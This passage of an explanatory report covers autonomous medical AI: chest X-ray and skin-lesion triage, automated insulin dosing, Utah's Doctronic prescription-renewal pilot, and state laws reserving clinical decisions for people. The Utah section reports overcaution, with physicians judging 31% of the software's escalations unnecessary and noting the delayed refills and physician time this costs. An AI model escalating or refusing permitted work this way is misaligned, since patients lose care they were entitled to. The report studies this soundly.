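ChestLink, from the Lithuanian company Oxipit, reports a chest X-ray without a radiologist only if it classifies the image as normal with high confidence. Radiologists read the rest, so it never diagnoses a disease. It received European certification in 2022 as a Class IIb device, the second-highest of the EU's risk classes. Oxipit says that at each hospital the program first runs on old X-rays to estimate how many it could clear, then drafts reports for radiologists to check, and only then reports alone.

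This method, selective reporting by confidence threshold, lets the developer choose how certain the program must be before it may report a film. With a higher threshold, the program reports fewer abnormal films as normal but leaves more normal ones for the radiologist. Two published evaluations of ChestLink show this trade-off. Plesner and colleagues (2023), in *Autonomous Chest Radiograph Reporting Using AI*, tested it on films from four hospitals around Copenhagen, and Keski-Filppula and colleagues (2022) tested it on films from primary care in Oulu, Finland.

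| | Copenhagen hospitals | Oulu primary care |
|---|---|---|
| Films analysed | 1,529 | 9,579 |
| Films that were abnormal | 1,100 (72%) | 4,935 (52%) |
| Films the program cleared | 130 (8.5%) | 1,701 (18%) |
| Abnormal films among those cleared | 10 (7.7%) | 9 (0.5%) |
| Sensitivity for abnormal films | 99.1% | 99.8% |

The sensitivities are almost the same, but a film cleared in Copenhagen was about 15 times as likely to be abnormal as one cleared in Finland. One reason is that the Copenhagen hospital patients were sicker, which left fewer normal films to clear. The Danish researchers also counted any abnormality, while the Finnish researchers counted only significant findings. The Finnish researchers re-read a film only when the program and the original radiologist disagreed, so their nine errors would not include a problem that both had missed. Those nine were minor, mainly slightly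 enlarged hearts and faint shadows. The Danish researchers classed one of their program's ten misses as critical.

The Danish study also found that the program had a sensitivity of 99.1% for abnormal films, compared with 72.3% for radiologists' reports, a comparison that *Artificial intelligence-assisted double reading of chest radiographs* repeats. This does not make the program the better reader, because it reached that sensitivity by also declining to clear 72% of the normal films. A program that cleared no films would have a sensitivity of 100%. Radiologists have to give an answer on every film, and they may leave out small findings that don't matter to the patient's care.

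ChestLink therefore saves the most work where most people are healthy. In preventive screening, between 1% and 20% of chest X-rays show disease, according to *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects*. If the Oulu rates held for 10,000 X-rays of which 5% were abnormal, the program would clear about 3,460, only one of them abnormal. In the Copenhagen hospitals, radiologists would still have had to read more than 90% of the X-rays.

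### Skin lesions

British general practitioners send patients with suspicious moles to the National Health Service's (NHS) urgent skin cancer pathway, and most of the lesions are harmless. DERM, an AI system from the London company Skin Analytics, sorts the lesions. A staff member photographs each one through a dermatoscope, a lit magnifying lens, and DERM assigns it to one of seven categories, which include melanoma, two other common skin cancers, precancerous conditions and benign lesions. Where a service uses DERM autonomously, a patient whose lesions are all classified as benign can go home without a dermatologist looking at the pictures. Dermatologists see the suspected cancers and any lesions that DERM cannot assess. In some services, a dermatologist also checks the benign results, so DERM only makes recommendations there.

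DERM had a Class II licence in the UK when Skin Analytics published the system's first results from routine use. In 2025, DERM obtained European certification in Class III, the highest risk class.

Those first results came from two NHS trusts. *Real-world post-deployment performance of a novel machine learning-based digital health technology* covered 1,150 confirmed cancers, including 249 melanomas. No patient the service discharged after a DERM assessment had come back with cancer in the same lesion. The company had set sensitivity targets of at least 95% for melanoma and squamous cell carcinoma and 90% for basal cell carcinoma, the most common and least dangerous skin cancer. At 95% sensitivity, a program would miss about 12 of 249 melanomas.

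The evidence on discharged patients is weaker than it sounds, because researchers can count the confirmed cancers that DERM flagged much more easily than the ones it missed. Doctors confirm skin cancer by examining tissue under a microscope, and they seldom remove a lesion that looks benign. A discharged patient with a slow-growing cancer may return years later or go to another hospital. *Real-world diagnostic performance of artificial intelligence in skin cancer screening* has the same limitation, because its accuracy figures are based on 353 lesions with a laboratory diagnosis.

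In a commentary on the two-trust study, Anderson, Lo and Guitera (2024) pointed out that Skin Analytics had changed the algorithm partway through, so the results combine two versions. In its *Response*, the company partly accepted a further criticism about attrition bias, which arises when a calculation leaves out patients whose outcome is unknown. The company said the effect was too small to undermine the findings, and that DERM still met its targets in a later report on about 30,000 lesions from 11 NHS deployments.

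The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the NHS on what to adopt, gave DERM a conditional recommendation in May 2025. For three years, NHS services may use it to assess adults on the urgent pathway, but only within a teledermatology service, in which dermatologists assess photographs remotely. The services must collect evidence on how accurate DERM is compared with those dermatologists and how much it reduces their workload. NICE also wants more data on people with black or brown skin, on whom there was little evidence. The comparison matters because dermatologists also miss cancers when they work from photographs, so DERM's error rate alone cannot show whether using it makes patients safer.

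### Automated insulin delivery

People with type 1 diabetes, and some with type 2, need insulin to lower their blood glucose. Too little insulin damages the body over years, while too much can cause a seizure or death within hours. In an automated system, a control algorithm connects a glucose sensor under the skin to an insulin pump. *Assessing the efficacy, safety and utility of fully closed-loop insulin delivery* sets out to test a fully automated system whose algorithm runs on the patient's phone.

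Control-IQ, a widely used algorithm from the American company Tandem, illustrates the loop:

1. **Reading.** The sensor sends a glucose value every five minutes.
2. **Prediction.** The algorithm estimates glucose 30 minutes ahead, taking into account the insulin already in the body.
3. **Dose.** If it predicts more than 160 milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL), it raises the background flow of insulin. Below 112.5 it reduces the flow, and below 70 it stops it. Above 180 it can also give an extra correction dose.
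4. **Safety limit.** It gives only 60% of the correction dose it calculates, and at most one correction an hour.

If the algorithm predicts a glucose level of 210 mg/dL for a patient in whom one unit of insulin lowers glucose by 50 mg/dL, reaching the target of 110 would take two units. The pump delivers 60% of that dose, or 1.2 units. Five minutes later, a new reading shows whether glucose has begun to fall. The algorithm can then reduce the next dose, but it cannot remove insulin already in the body.

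Control-IQ is a "hybrid" system, which means that the patient still enters meals, a step that fully closed systems do not require. When someone needs to intervene, both kinds of system usually alert the patient rather than a clinician. If the sensor loses its signal, the pump returns to a flow rate that the patient and clinician set in advance.

The FDA granted premarket approval to the first hybrid system, Medtronic's MiniMed 670G, in September 2016, a year and a half before it authorised IDx-DR. In 2019 the agency used the De Novo route to create a moderate-risk category for control algorithms that work with different makers' pumps and sensors, starting with Control-IQ.

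#### Trial results

Researchers usually measure time in range, the share of the day that a patient's glucose stays between 70 and 180 mg/dL. Brown and colleagues (2019) randomly assigned 168 people with type 1 diabetes to Control-IQ or to a pump with a sensor but no automatic dosing. Over six months, time in range rose from 61% to 71% with Control-IQ and stayed at 59% without it.

Results in type 2 diabetes are more recent. Ali, Bilal and colleagues (2026), in *Closed‐Loop Automated Insulin Delivery in Patients With Type 2 Diabetes*, pooled ten randomised trials with 786 participants and found that automated delivery increased time in the target glucose range by 22 percentage points, or more than five hours a day. The trials were small, with fewer than 80 people on average, and better glucose control is only indirect evidence that patients will avoid blindness or kidney failure.

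The systems have also helped patients who are hard to treat. *Automated Insulin Delivery for Patients with Type 2 Diabetes* describes a trial of a fully closed system in 26 people on dialysis. They spent 53% of the time in the target glucose range, compared with 38% on their usual treatment, and slightly less time with low glucose. One participant had a severe low during the automated period, while the algorithm was not running. In *Efficacy and Safety of Open-Source Hybrid Closed-Loop Automated Insulin Delivery*, 49 patients having surgery used either an open-source system or an ordinary pump. Time in range was 76% with the automated system and 61% with the pump, with no increase in low glucose.

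#### Recalls

Major recalls have often involved the equipment around the algorithm. In 2024 Tandem recalled a version of its iPhone app that kept crashing and restarting, which drained the pump's battery until insulin delivery stopped. The FDA's notice listed 224 injuries and no deaths. In November 2025 Abbott warned that some of its FreeStyle Libre 3 sensors gave falsely low readings. It had received 736 reports of serious harm and seven of deaths possibly linked to the fault.

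People who dose themselves also use those sensors, so the figures do not measure the harm from automation. But a false low reading is a particular problem for an automated system, because the algorithm withholds insulin that the patient needs. A patient who feels unwell may doubt the reading and check it with a finger prick, but the algorithm has no other source of information.

#### Why it met little resistance

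Insulin is one of the more dangerous drugs that patients take at home, yet dosing it by algorithm has caused far less dispute than AI that prescribes. The drug's risk therefore cannot explain the difference. A more likely explanation is that the algorithm took over work patients had done themselves, estimating doses several times a day and waking at night to check for low blood sugar. Physicians still diagnose the diabetes, prescribe insulin and choose the settings. Some patients wanted the automation so much that they built open-source versions before companies sold any.

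Quick feedback also makes the delegation easier to accept, because the sensor shows the effect of a dose within the hour and the patient can watch it on a screen. When a program renews a prescription for a blood pressure tablet, weeks may pass before anyone learns that the renewal was a mistake. Marketing may also have helped, since makers sold these products as pumps and "control algorithms" and rarely as AI doctors.

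### What the four cases share

Each system performs a narrow task, defaults to a cautious action when a result is uncertain, and has a person who takes over. Researchers can check each system against a standard, but these standards vary in quality.

| System | When in doubt | Who takes over | What shows whether it was right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retinal screening | Refers the patient or gives no result | Eye specialist | Expert grading of better photographs |
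| ChestLink | Does not report the film | Radiologist | Agreement among several radiologists |
| DERM | Refers the patient | Dermatologist | Laboratory diagnosis, usually only for lesions that doctors remove |
| Automated insulin | Gives less insulin, or returns to a preset rate | Patient, then clinician | The next glucose reading |

Errors are easiest to detect in insulin systems, because the patient's glucose is measured after every dose. They are hardest to detect in DERM's most important decision, whether to discharge a patient, because a patient it wrongly discharges may never have the test that would reveal the error. Retinal programs and ChestLink fall in between, because researchers can re-read a sample of cleared images at any time, but nobody is required to do so in ordinary use.

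Caution also often burdens the patient or the clinic. An unreadable photograph or a false alarm sends the patient to a specialist, a visit the program was supposed to avoid, and the Tanzanian figures suggest that many people never go. An insulin pump cannot be made safe simply by having it give less insulin, because a patient with type 1 diabetes who gets none can become dangerously ill within a day. A pump that loses its sensor therefore has to keep delivering insulin without glucose readings.

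## Prescribing by AI in Utah

In January 2026 Utah announced that software from the company Doctronic would renew prescriptions for people with long-term conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and depression. Retinal cameras and insulin pumps reached patients through federal device law, but Doctronic also faced a state rule that only licensed professionals may authorise a prescription. Utah agreed not to enforce that rule for a year, but only for Doctronic and only for renewals. *Testing the Boundaries of Artificial Intelligence in Care Delivery*, an analysis by the law firm Sheppard Mullin, calls this a significant departure from how states usually control medical practice.

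### How the state sets a rule aside

The Utah Legislature created the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy in 2024 within the state's Department of Commerce. The office runs a regulatory sandbox, a supervised, time-limited arrangement that relaxes named rules for one product. The office cannot rewrite a rule, and it can relax one only if the head of the agency that enforces the rule also signs. For the health professions, that agency is usually the Division of Professional Licensing. The Utah Legislature's *Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy Amendments* (2026) set the current terms, which took effect on 6 May. An agreement runs for up to 12 months, and the office may extend it twice. The office must audit the company regularly and can end the agreement at any time, for any reason.

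Doctronic signed an agreement with the office and the division in October 2025. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) is the signed version, despite the word "draft" in its title. The division promised not to act against Doctronic for unlicensed practice when the software authorises a renewal. The software also counts as meeting several duties of a telehealth provider, such as documenting the patient's history, if it follows an agreed procedure.

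Under another clause, the division will not discipline a physician for unprofessional conduct merely for being the named prescriber on a renewal the software issued, if the physician had no direct contact with the patient. All other law still applies, including privacy law, a patient's right to sue and the FDA's authority over medical devices.

### One renewal, step by step

Suppose a woman in Utah has no refills left for lisinopril, a blood pressure tablet. She opens Doctronic's website, which checks that she is in Utah. Before the software discusses her prescription, it must tell her that it is AI, how Doctronic will use her data and how she can complain to the state. She then proves her identity, typically with a government ID and a selfie, according to Medical Economics (2026). This stops people from collecting duplicate refills through several accounts.

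Next she photographs her pill bottle or an old label. The software reads the drug, the dose and the name, and compares the name with her ID. If it cannot match them, it stops and gives her an email address for technical support. If they match, it queries Surescripts, a network that holds records of the prescriptions American pharmacies have filled. If it finds a more recent prescription with a different dose, it sends the case to a clinician licensed in Utah.

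The software then asks her how she takes the drug and why, whether it is working, and whether she has side effects. It also asks about her other medicines and supplements, allergies, recent illnesses and blood tests. With lisinopril, a persistent dry cough would matter, and so would pregnancy, because the drug can harm a fetus.

If her answers fit the guidelines, the software can approve a supply for 30, 60 or 90 days. If they do not, it sends the case to a physician, and she can ask for a physician at any point. The software cannot change the dose or start a new drug. The pharmacist sees that the renewal came from an AI system and can refer it to one of Doctronic's physicians before dispensing. She pays $4, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026), and must see a clinician after a limited number of renewals.

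The software has much less information about a patient than the patient's own doctor could have. In a policy memorandum of 6 May, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (2026) described Surescripts as a record of what pharmacies dispensed, whereas a full health record is "a clinical narrative". Surescripts would not show that a patient's kidney function had fallen, or that a specialist had told the patient last week to stop taking the tablets. The office conceded that such gaps matter most in chronic disease, the kind of illness the pilot covers.

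The office nevertheless decided not to require access to health records. It argued that ordinary renewals are often made with little information too. A covering clinician may give limited attention to each request in a queue, and a Utah pharmacist can already dispense an emergency refill, usually for 30 days, without the prescriber's approval. About 22% of adults in the state have no primary care provider, so a requirement might exclude many of the people the pilot is meant to help. The office recommended that Doctronic urge patients to share their records or accept a free telehealth visit, and ask those who decline both to give a reason.

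An emergency refill is a weak comparison because it happens once and the pharmacist may know the patient, whereas Doctronic's patients could renew prescriptions for months without anyone examining them. Clinicians working through a queue of renewal requests are a better comparison, but the office admitted that national data on how carefully they review each request are limited.

### Which drugs it can renew

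The signed agreement listed 192 drugs, including vitamin D, statins, contraceptives, antidepressants and blood thinners. It excluded controlled substances, such as opioids, and injectables. Doctronic therefore cannot renew insulin, though pumps already set insulin doses by algorithm. The office's memorandum also excludes short courses of antibiotics and drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring.

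The laboratory exclusion does not rule out every drug that may need blood tests. The blood thinner apixaban and the diuretic chlorthalidone were on the list from the start. In the same memorandum, the office proposed that Doctronic should hold current blood test results before renewing apixaban and obtain a blood test soon after the first refill of chlorthalidone.

Members of the state's medical and pharmacy boards had criticised the inclusion of several drugs on the list. The office removed flecainide, a heart rhythm drug, and butalbital, a barbiturate in some headache tablets. For blood thinners, it proposed questions about bleeding, recent neurological decline and planned surgery, and any "yes" would go to a physician. It also wanted patients on these drugs to see a physician at about day 90, and wanted to bar the software from renewing short courses of steroids. Doctronic hopes to add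 drugs to the list. Its co-founder Matt Pavelle mentioned diabetes drugs and GLP-1s, the class that includes the new weight-loss injections, as candidates once the system has proved safe.

### Review stages and the physician's name

Under the signed agreement, physicians check less as the pilot goes on.

| Phase | Patients | What physicians check | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | First 250 | Every renewal, before the pharmacy receives it | Physician |
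| Two | Next 1,000 | Every renewal, after the software has sent it | Software |
| Three | All later patients | 5–10% of renewals each month | Software |

Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes phase two as a check on 10% of cases, a much lighter check than the agreement requires.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy later tightened the requirements for moving to phase two. According to its *Frequently Asked Questions*, each group of medications now advances separately, after 250 prescriptions within that group and only with the office's approval. The change makes sense because 250 refills made up mostly of statins would reveal little about blood thinners. If the groups are the nine classes on the drug list, the last group can't advance until physicians have approved a total of at least 2,250 prescriptions in advance.

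The change does not fix another weakness in the original agreement, which listed what Doctronic must measure, including how often physicians agree with the software, but set no thresholds the company had to meet.

Every prescription goes out under a physician's name, licence and national identification number. In phase one, that physician or a colleague has approved the case. In phases two and three, the prescription still carries a physician's name even if no physician has looked at the request. The office says the physician has approved such refills "through the protocol" that physicians set for the software. It also says the licensing standards for these professionals have not changed, which is hard to reconcile with the clause protecting named prescribers from discipline.

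The name on the prescription gives a pharmacist someone to call and an injured patient someone to identify, but it does not show that anyone reviewed the case. In phase one the system only makes recommendations, although news reports and law firms have called it autonomous since its launch. It would become autonomous in phase two, regardless of whose name is used.

### The first five months

In May 2026, the state published results from the first five months. According to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*, the software recommended renewal in 72% of cases and escalated the other 28%. The reviewing physician agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, before approving the rest. Physicians considered 69% of the escalations appropriate and 31% overcautious.

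| Software's decision | Requests | First physician agreed | First physician disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renew | 720 | 655 | 65 |
| Escalate | 280 | 193 | 87 |

The first physician therefore agreed with the software in about 85% of all cases. In most of the disagreements, the software was more cautious than the physician. The state welcomed this caution in a new system, though each unnecessary escalation takes a physician's time and delays a refill.

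Doctronic prefers to cite a figure of 97%, which includes second opinions. A second physician reviewed the 65 cases in which the first had wanted more information and thought the renewal was fine in about 43 of them, which brings the total to 698 of 720. As Fierce Healthcare describes the procedure, the second physician did not review the 655 renewals that the first had approved, and might have objected to some of them. This procedure could therefore raise the agreement rate but not lower it. The second opinions do show that physicians often disagree with each other about refills, so 100% agreement with any one physician is an unrealistic target.

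Doctronic's own physicians reviewed each case, based on the information the software had collected. If the software failed to ask about a symptom, or the patient forgot to mention a drug, the reviewer would probably have missed it too. Doctronic also rated the risk in the cases where its physicians and software disagreed, and rated none above "minor-to-moderate", according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. An outside team that deliberately attacked the system found possible vulnerabilities, but the office concluded that they posed little danger to ordinary users.

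Neither TechTarget nor Fierce Healthcare reported how many cases the percentages were based on. Later figures suggest the number was small. The Utah Investigative Journalism Project obtained data that Doctronic had given the state, and the broadcaster KUER published them on 22 October. According to Nonalgorithmic, patients made 2,317 requests from January to September, and the AI completed fewer than 600 of them. That is about a quarter, far below the 72% in the May results. Perhaps many requests ended before the software reached a clinical decision, because the drug was not on the list, the label did not match or the patient gave up. In that case, the 72% would apply only to patients who got through the earlier steps, and the service would be less convenient than it appears.

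The pilot was still in phase one seven months after its launch. If the about 600 completed refills are the ones that count towards the new thresholds, at most two groups of medications could have reached 250 by the end of September. The original 12 months ended in October. In its FAQ in late November, the office still described any continuation as its own decision and announced none, while Nonalgorithmic was describing the service as available.

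An independent review has begun. State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a slide presentation for the Medical Licensing Board, lists outside validation of Doctronic's data among the office's improvements to the pilot. Stevens (2026) reported in *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* that the office announced outside evaluators and a new group of pilots in October. According to the FAQ, auditing firms and academic health organisations will examine decision logs and test the safeguards, but it gives no findings.

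### What a clean safety record can prove

About three months into the pilot, the office had received no reports of serious safety incidents. The strength of this evidence depends on how many refills the pilot had covered by then.

If every refill carries the same chance *p* of serious harm, the chance that *n* refills in a row cause none is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest *p* at which *n* refills would still cause no serious harm at least 5% of the time is roughly 3/*n*. This approximation is known as the rule of three.

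| Refills with no serious harm | Highest true rate compatible with the record (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 250 | 1.2%, or 1 in 83 |
| 600 | 0.5%, or 1 in 200 |
| 1,250 | 0.24%, or 1 in 417 |
| 30,000 | 0.01%, or 1 in 10,000 |

So even with a perfect record in phase one, the true rate of serious harm could be one patient in 83. After a perfect record through both phases, it could still be one in 417, and at that rate a million refills would seriously harm about 2,400 people. The true rate could be far lower, even close to zero, but results from the first 1,250 patients cannot show that.

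The rule also depends on someone finding every harm. Doctronic must report complaints and any bad outcomes "of which Participant becomes aware", but a patient who has a stroke at home may not think to tell the company that renewed the tablets. In phase one a physician approves each renewal, so a clean record would show how safe the software and the physician are together. Evidence on the software alone begins only in phase two.

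Ordinary renewals also harm some patients, as do missed renewals. The office cites estimates that failure to take medicines as prescribed is associated with about 125,000 American deaths a year. Doctronic could therefore cause some harm and still be an improvement. But the agreement does not provide for a comparison group of similar patients who renew in the usual way, so it will be hard to tell from the pilot whether Doctronic is better.

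### Other Utah pilots

Utah has approved four more companies for clinical pilots.

| Company | What its software may do | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Legion Health | Renew psychiatric drugs such as antidepressants | No benzodiazepines or antipsychotics; escalates suicidal thoughts, signs of mania and pregnancy |
| August AI | Renew drugs on its own approved list | No controlled substances, new prescriptions or dose changes |
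| Nolla Health | Diagnose mild acne and prescribe creams and gels | Adults only; no oral drugs; excludes severe acne and pregnancy |
| Expect Fitness | Assess patients and plan pelvic floor exercises | Conservative physical therapy only |

Utah set a stricter test for Legion than for Doctronic. The state's Department of Commerce requires Legion to reach more than 98% agreement with physicians over the first 250 requests, so five disagreements would fail it, and more than 99% over the next 1,000. Doctronic's 91% agreement rate from first reviewers would fall well short, though the two rates are not strictly comparable because Legion's covers a narrower group of drugs.

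The Nolla, Expect Fitness and August AI pilots began in October 2026 (ASCO AI in Oncology, *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions*, 2026). All three could eventually deliver drugs or care plans without a human reviewing them first, according to Vaidya's *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health* (2026).

Nolla's pilot leaves more decisions to software than the refill pilots do, even though acne cream is less dangerous than many of Doctronic's drugs. When software renews lisinopril, a clinician has already examined the patient, diagnosed high blood pressure and chosen the drug, and the patient has already taken it. The software only has to check whether anything has changed. For a first prescription, the software must make the diagnosis, and it could mistake another skin disease for acne. It must also choose the treatment, and nobody yet knows how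 the patient will react to it.

A refusal, on the other hand, does less harm when the request is for a first acne prescription, because the patient can usually wait for an appointment. A patient who runs out of a heart drug may not be able to wait, so software that escalates too many refill requests can also do harm.

Because this was a bigger step, Utah chose a low-risk condition and added reviewers. At first, two independent physicians must approve each of the AI's prescriptions. The company can apply to move to retrospective review after hundreds of cases with at least 95% agreement and no missed hard stops, which are conditions that require the software to hand over the case. A severe adverse event returns the system to full human review. The agreement threshold is lower than Legion's, which seems defensible for a skin cream but would not be for a psychiatric drug.

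### The dispute over the pilot

The Utah Medical Licensing Board advises the state on regulating physicians, but it learned of the Doctronic pilot only after the service was live. On 20 April, in a letter signed by 11 of its 14 members, the board strongly recommended suspending the pilot immediately (Utah Medical Licensing Board, 2026). It argued that every refill calls for a fresh clinical assessment of the dose, side effects and possible interactions. Without one, a patient may stay on an outdated treatment for months or years.

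The state refused the next day. Officials replied in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) that medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch and that physicians were still approving every refill. They also complained that the Board had acted outside a public meeting.

The reply was a good answer for phase one, when the pilot had more physician review than many ordinary renewals get. It did less to answer the Board's objection to the period after phase one, when the software would decide before any physician review. The Board also compared the software with how a careful physician should handle a refill, while the office's later memorandum compared it with how busy clinics often handle one. The office has since formed a working group with the Board, which now comments on new proposals.

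Michelle Mello, a professor of health policy and law at Stanford, published a more detailed criticism in *JAMA Health Forum*. According to Stanford Law School's *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), the main criticisms are that there was little evidence of how well the system worked before launch and that the state had no plans for an independent evaluation. Doctronic's proposal relied on a company study of 500 urgent-care visits, in which its AI and the clinicians agreed on the leading diagnosis in 81% of cases and on treatment in 99.2%. But diagnosing a new problem is a different task from judging whether a patient should stay on a drug for years.

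Mello also thought the contract was unclear about Doctronic's responsibility for injuries, and warned of "scope creep", in which a company changes or expands an accepted system without the same scrutiny. That could begin with the longer drug list Pavelle hopes for. According to Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*, Mello still wrote that the pilot deserved "thoughtful analysis—not dismissal out of hand", because many patients struggle to get renewals. Utah has since begun an independent evaluation, demanded changes to Doctronic's liability terms and listed Mello among its advisers.

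The American Medical Association has urged caution and wants clinicians to remain central to prescribing. Drug Topics (2026) reported that pharmacists worry a patient's usual doctor would not know about a renewal without looking for it. That doctor might have been relying on the next refill request as a reason to call the patient in for a blood test.

Marginal Revolution's *Doc in a Box* (2026) quotes Doctronic's founders, who argue that a consultation costing a few dollars today will cost pennies in a few years, so AI that safely handled even a fraction of care would ease the shortage of doctors. That argument depends mostly on safety, and a few hundred refills under physician review are not yet enough to establish whether the AI is safe.

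### Licensing AI as a prescriber

The pilots are temporary, so Utah will eventually have to let them lapse or change its law. The office's slides for the Board outline several possible models. One would keep AI under a collaborating physician. Another would treat it much like a new doctor. The FDA would evaluate its training, the state would supervise a "digital residency", and the licensing division would police it afterwards. Eric Bressman, a physician at the University of Pennsylvania, has also called for licensing AI, arguing that common standards protect patients from unproven practitioners.

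A state licence might not be enough for an AI to prescribe legally. ICT&health's *AI autonomously prescribes drugs. Is it safe?* notes that legal experts see a possible conflict between Utah's pilot and federal law, which requires a prescription from a practitioner licensed by law to administer the drug. Putting a physician's name on every order probably reduces that risk, so the state has a reason to keep doing so even after the physician stops reading the cases.

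Under H.R. 238, the Healthy Technology Act of 2025, AI could count as a practitioner eligible to prescribe if the state concerned authorised it and the FDA had approved, cleared or authorised the product. Utah's agreement with Doctronic provides only the state permission. Representative David Schweikert of Arizona introduced the bill in January 2025, and the House referred it to the Energy and Commerce Committee. It will lapse in early January 2027, when the current Congress ends, unless it becomes law first.

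Other states could copy Utah sooner. The law firm Hooper Lundy lists Arizona, Delaware and Texas among the states with active sandboxes, and expects similar disputes there between AI offices and medical regulators. Doctronic has talked to regulators in Arizona. Utah had about 40 new pilot proposals to evaluate when the office presented to the Board.

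## Laws that reserve medical decisions for people

While Utah was relaxing its rules for AI prescribers, other states passed laws that reserve particular medical decisions for people. Few of these laws ban AI from medicine. Most prohibit software from doing one thing by itself, such as counselling a patient or refusing to pay for treatment, but allow it to do supporting work. European law more often permits autonomous decisions, subject to conditions.

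### Therapy

Illinois and Nevada restricted AI in psychotherapy in 2025. *5 states restrict AI therapy chatbots in 2026* (Becker's Behavioral Health, 2026) lists Colorado, Maine, Rhode Island, Tennessee and Vermont as the states that followed. Most of these laws rely on the state's authority to license professionals, the same authority that Utah agreed not to use against Doctronic.

Illinois's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act* allows only licensed professionals to offer therapy to the public. They may not let AI "make independent therapeutic decisions", hold therapeutic conversations with clients, or "detect emotions or mental states". AI may draft a treatment plan, but only with the professional's "review and approval". It may also schedule appointments, process bills, write up therapy notes and look for trends in anonymised data. If AI helps with a recorded or transcribed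 session, the client must first consent in writing. Each violation carries a penalty of up to $10,000. The act's definition of a licensed professional excludes physicians, so its limits on how professionals use AI do not appear to bind psychiatrists.

The Nevada Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 406* (2025) does cover psychiatrists, and it bars clinicians from using AI in providing mental health care "directly to a patient". This is stricter than Illinois's law, because it apparently stops therapists from adopting an AI's treatment plan even after reviewing it. Nevada still allows AI for scheduling, billing and organising session notes, but clinicians must "independently review the accuracy" of any notes it produces. Companies face fines of up to $15,000 for offering a system "specifically programmed" to do what would count as mental health care if a person did it. A general-purpose chatbot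 that ends up counselling a distressed user may not count as "specifically programmed" to do so. Nevada also bars public schools from using AI in place of counsellors, psychologists and social workers for pupils' mental health.

Colorado's *House Bill 26-1195*, in force since August 2026, lets AI take part in a therapeutic conversation only with "synchronous, real-time interaction" between the therapist, the AI and the client. Its definition of "synchronous" expressly excludes reviewing a conversation afterwards. For treatment plans, Colorado accepts prior human review.

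Vermont's approach is less strict. The Vermont General Assembly's *An act relating to regulating the use of artificial intelligence* (2026) defines a therapeutic decision as "the final clinical determination" about a diagnosis or about choosing, changing or ending treatment. A professional may use AI tools that comply with federal privacy law if the professional "reviews and approves" the services. Patients can sue companies that break the law.

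The two states also differ on FDA-authorised apps. In Vermont, a patient may use one if a professional prescribes or recommends it. Colorado exempts an FDA-authorised product only if it "does not diagnose or treat mental health disorders", so the exemption seems not to cover an app authorised to treat depression.

Some states regulate only what companies claim. Tennessee bars companies from presenting an AI system as a qualified mental health professional. Nebraska requires chatbots to disclose that they are AI and bars services from presenting themselves as designed to provide professional mental health care, according to Hooper Lundy's *Nebraska and Maine Pass Laws Addressing Chatbots and Mental Health*. A company can comply with such rules by changing its marketing without changing the software. Similarly, the Daily Herald reported that a website disclaimer might be enough to avoid a penalty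 under the Illinois law, whose enforcement depends on complaints.

### California's rule for all clinical care

California's AB 1979 covers more than therapy. The California Nurses Association sponsored the bill, and legislators changed the main duty it imposes before Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 30 September 2026.

The April draft required health facilities to ensure that "no clinical decision is based solely on the output" of decision-support software, according to the Medical Board of California's *Legislative Analysis* (2026). It also required a licensed professional to exercise independent judgement when approving such a decision. By July, facilities had only to take "reasonable steps" to ensure that the professional "retains the ability" to exercise that judgement, according to a later analysis from the board. The July wording governs working conditions instead of how each decision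 is made, so a facility could comply even if a tired nurse accepted every suggestion during a shift.

According to the California State Board of Behavioral Sciences' *Bill Analysis* (2026), the July text also contained two firm bans. Facilities may not use AI to direct unlicensed staff in clinical work that needs a licence, or let AI perform clinical functions independently. Read literally, the second ban could apply to a program such as IDx-DR, which diagnoses without a clinician.

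On the same day, Newsom vetoed two related bills. AB 2575 addressed protection for clinicians who override decision-support software and responsibility when they do not (Nonalgorithmic, *California kept clinical judgment in the law*, 2026). California hospitals must let nurses disagree with the software, but nurses who do so gained no specific protection from AB 2575. The other bill, SB 903, would have restricted AI therapy much as Illinois does. It had passed 40–0 in the Senate and 74–1 in the Assembly (LegiScan, *CA SB903*, 2026).

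### Who may refuse to pay

American insurers often decide before a treatment whether they will pay for it, a process called prior authorisation. They can refuse if they judge the treatment medically unnecessary. The patient's doctor may still provide it, but many patients cannot afford it unless the insurer pays, so a refusal often determines what care they get.

Under California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, an insurer's software "shall not deny, delay, or modify health care services" on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issue, may make those decisions, and must first consider the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's own history. The software may not base its output solely on data about groups of patients. The law does not stop software from approving a request on its own.

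Other states limit AI's role in denials to different degrees. Texas bars automated systems from making an adverse decision "wholly or partly". Arizona requires a medical director to review each denial individually and exercise independent medical judgement. Nebraska says only that AI may not be the "sole basis" of a denial, so a decision could still rest almost entirely on the software. The Nevada Legislature's *SB128* (2025) would likewise have stopped insurers from relying "solely" on AI to deny a request. Recording Law's *Nevada AI Laws and Regulation* (2026) reports that the governor vetoed a bill to restrict AI in health insurance decisions.

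Since 2024, federal rules have required Medicare Advantage plans, the private plans that cover more than half of Medicare's beneficiaries, to judge medical necessity from the individual patient's circumstances. A health professional with relevant expertise must review a denial before the plan issues it. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, told plans in February 2024 that an algorithm may assist them, but that they may not end a patient's nursing-home coverage merely because an algorithm predicted that the patient would be ready to leave by a certain date.

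#### The nH Predict lawsuit

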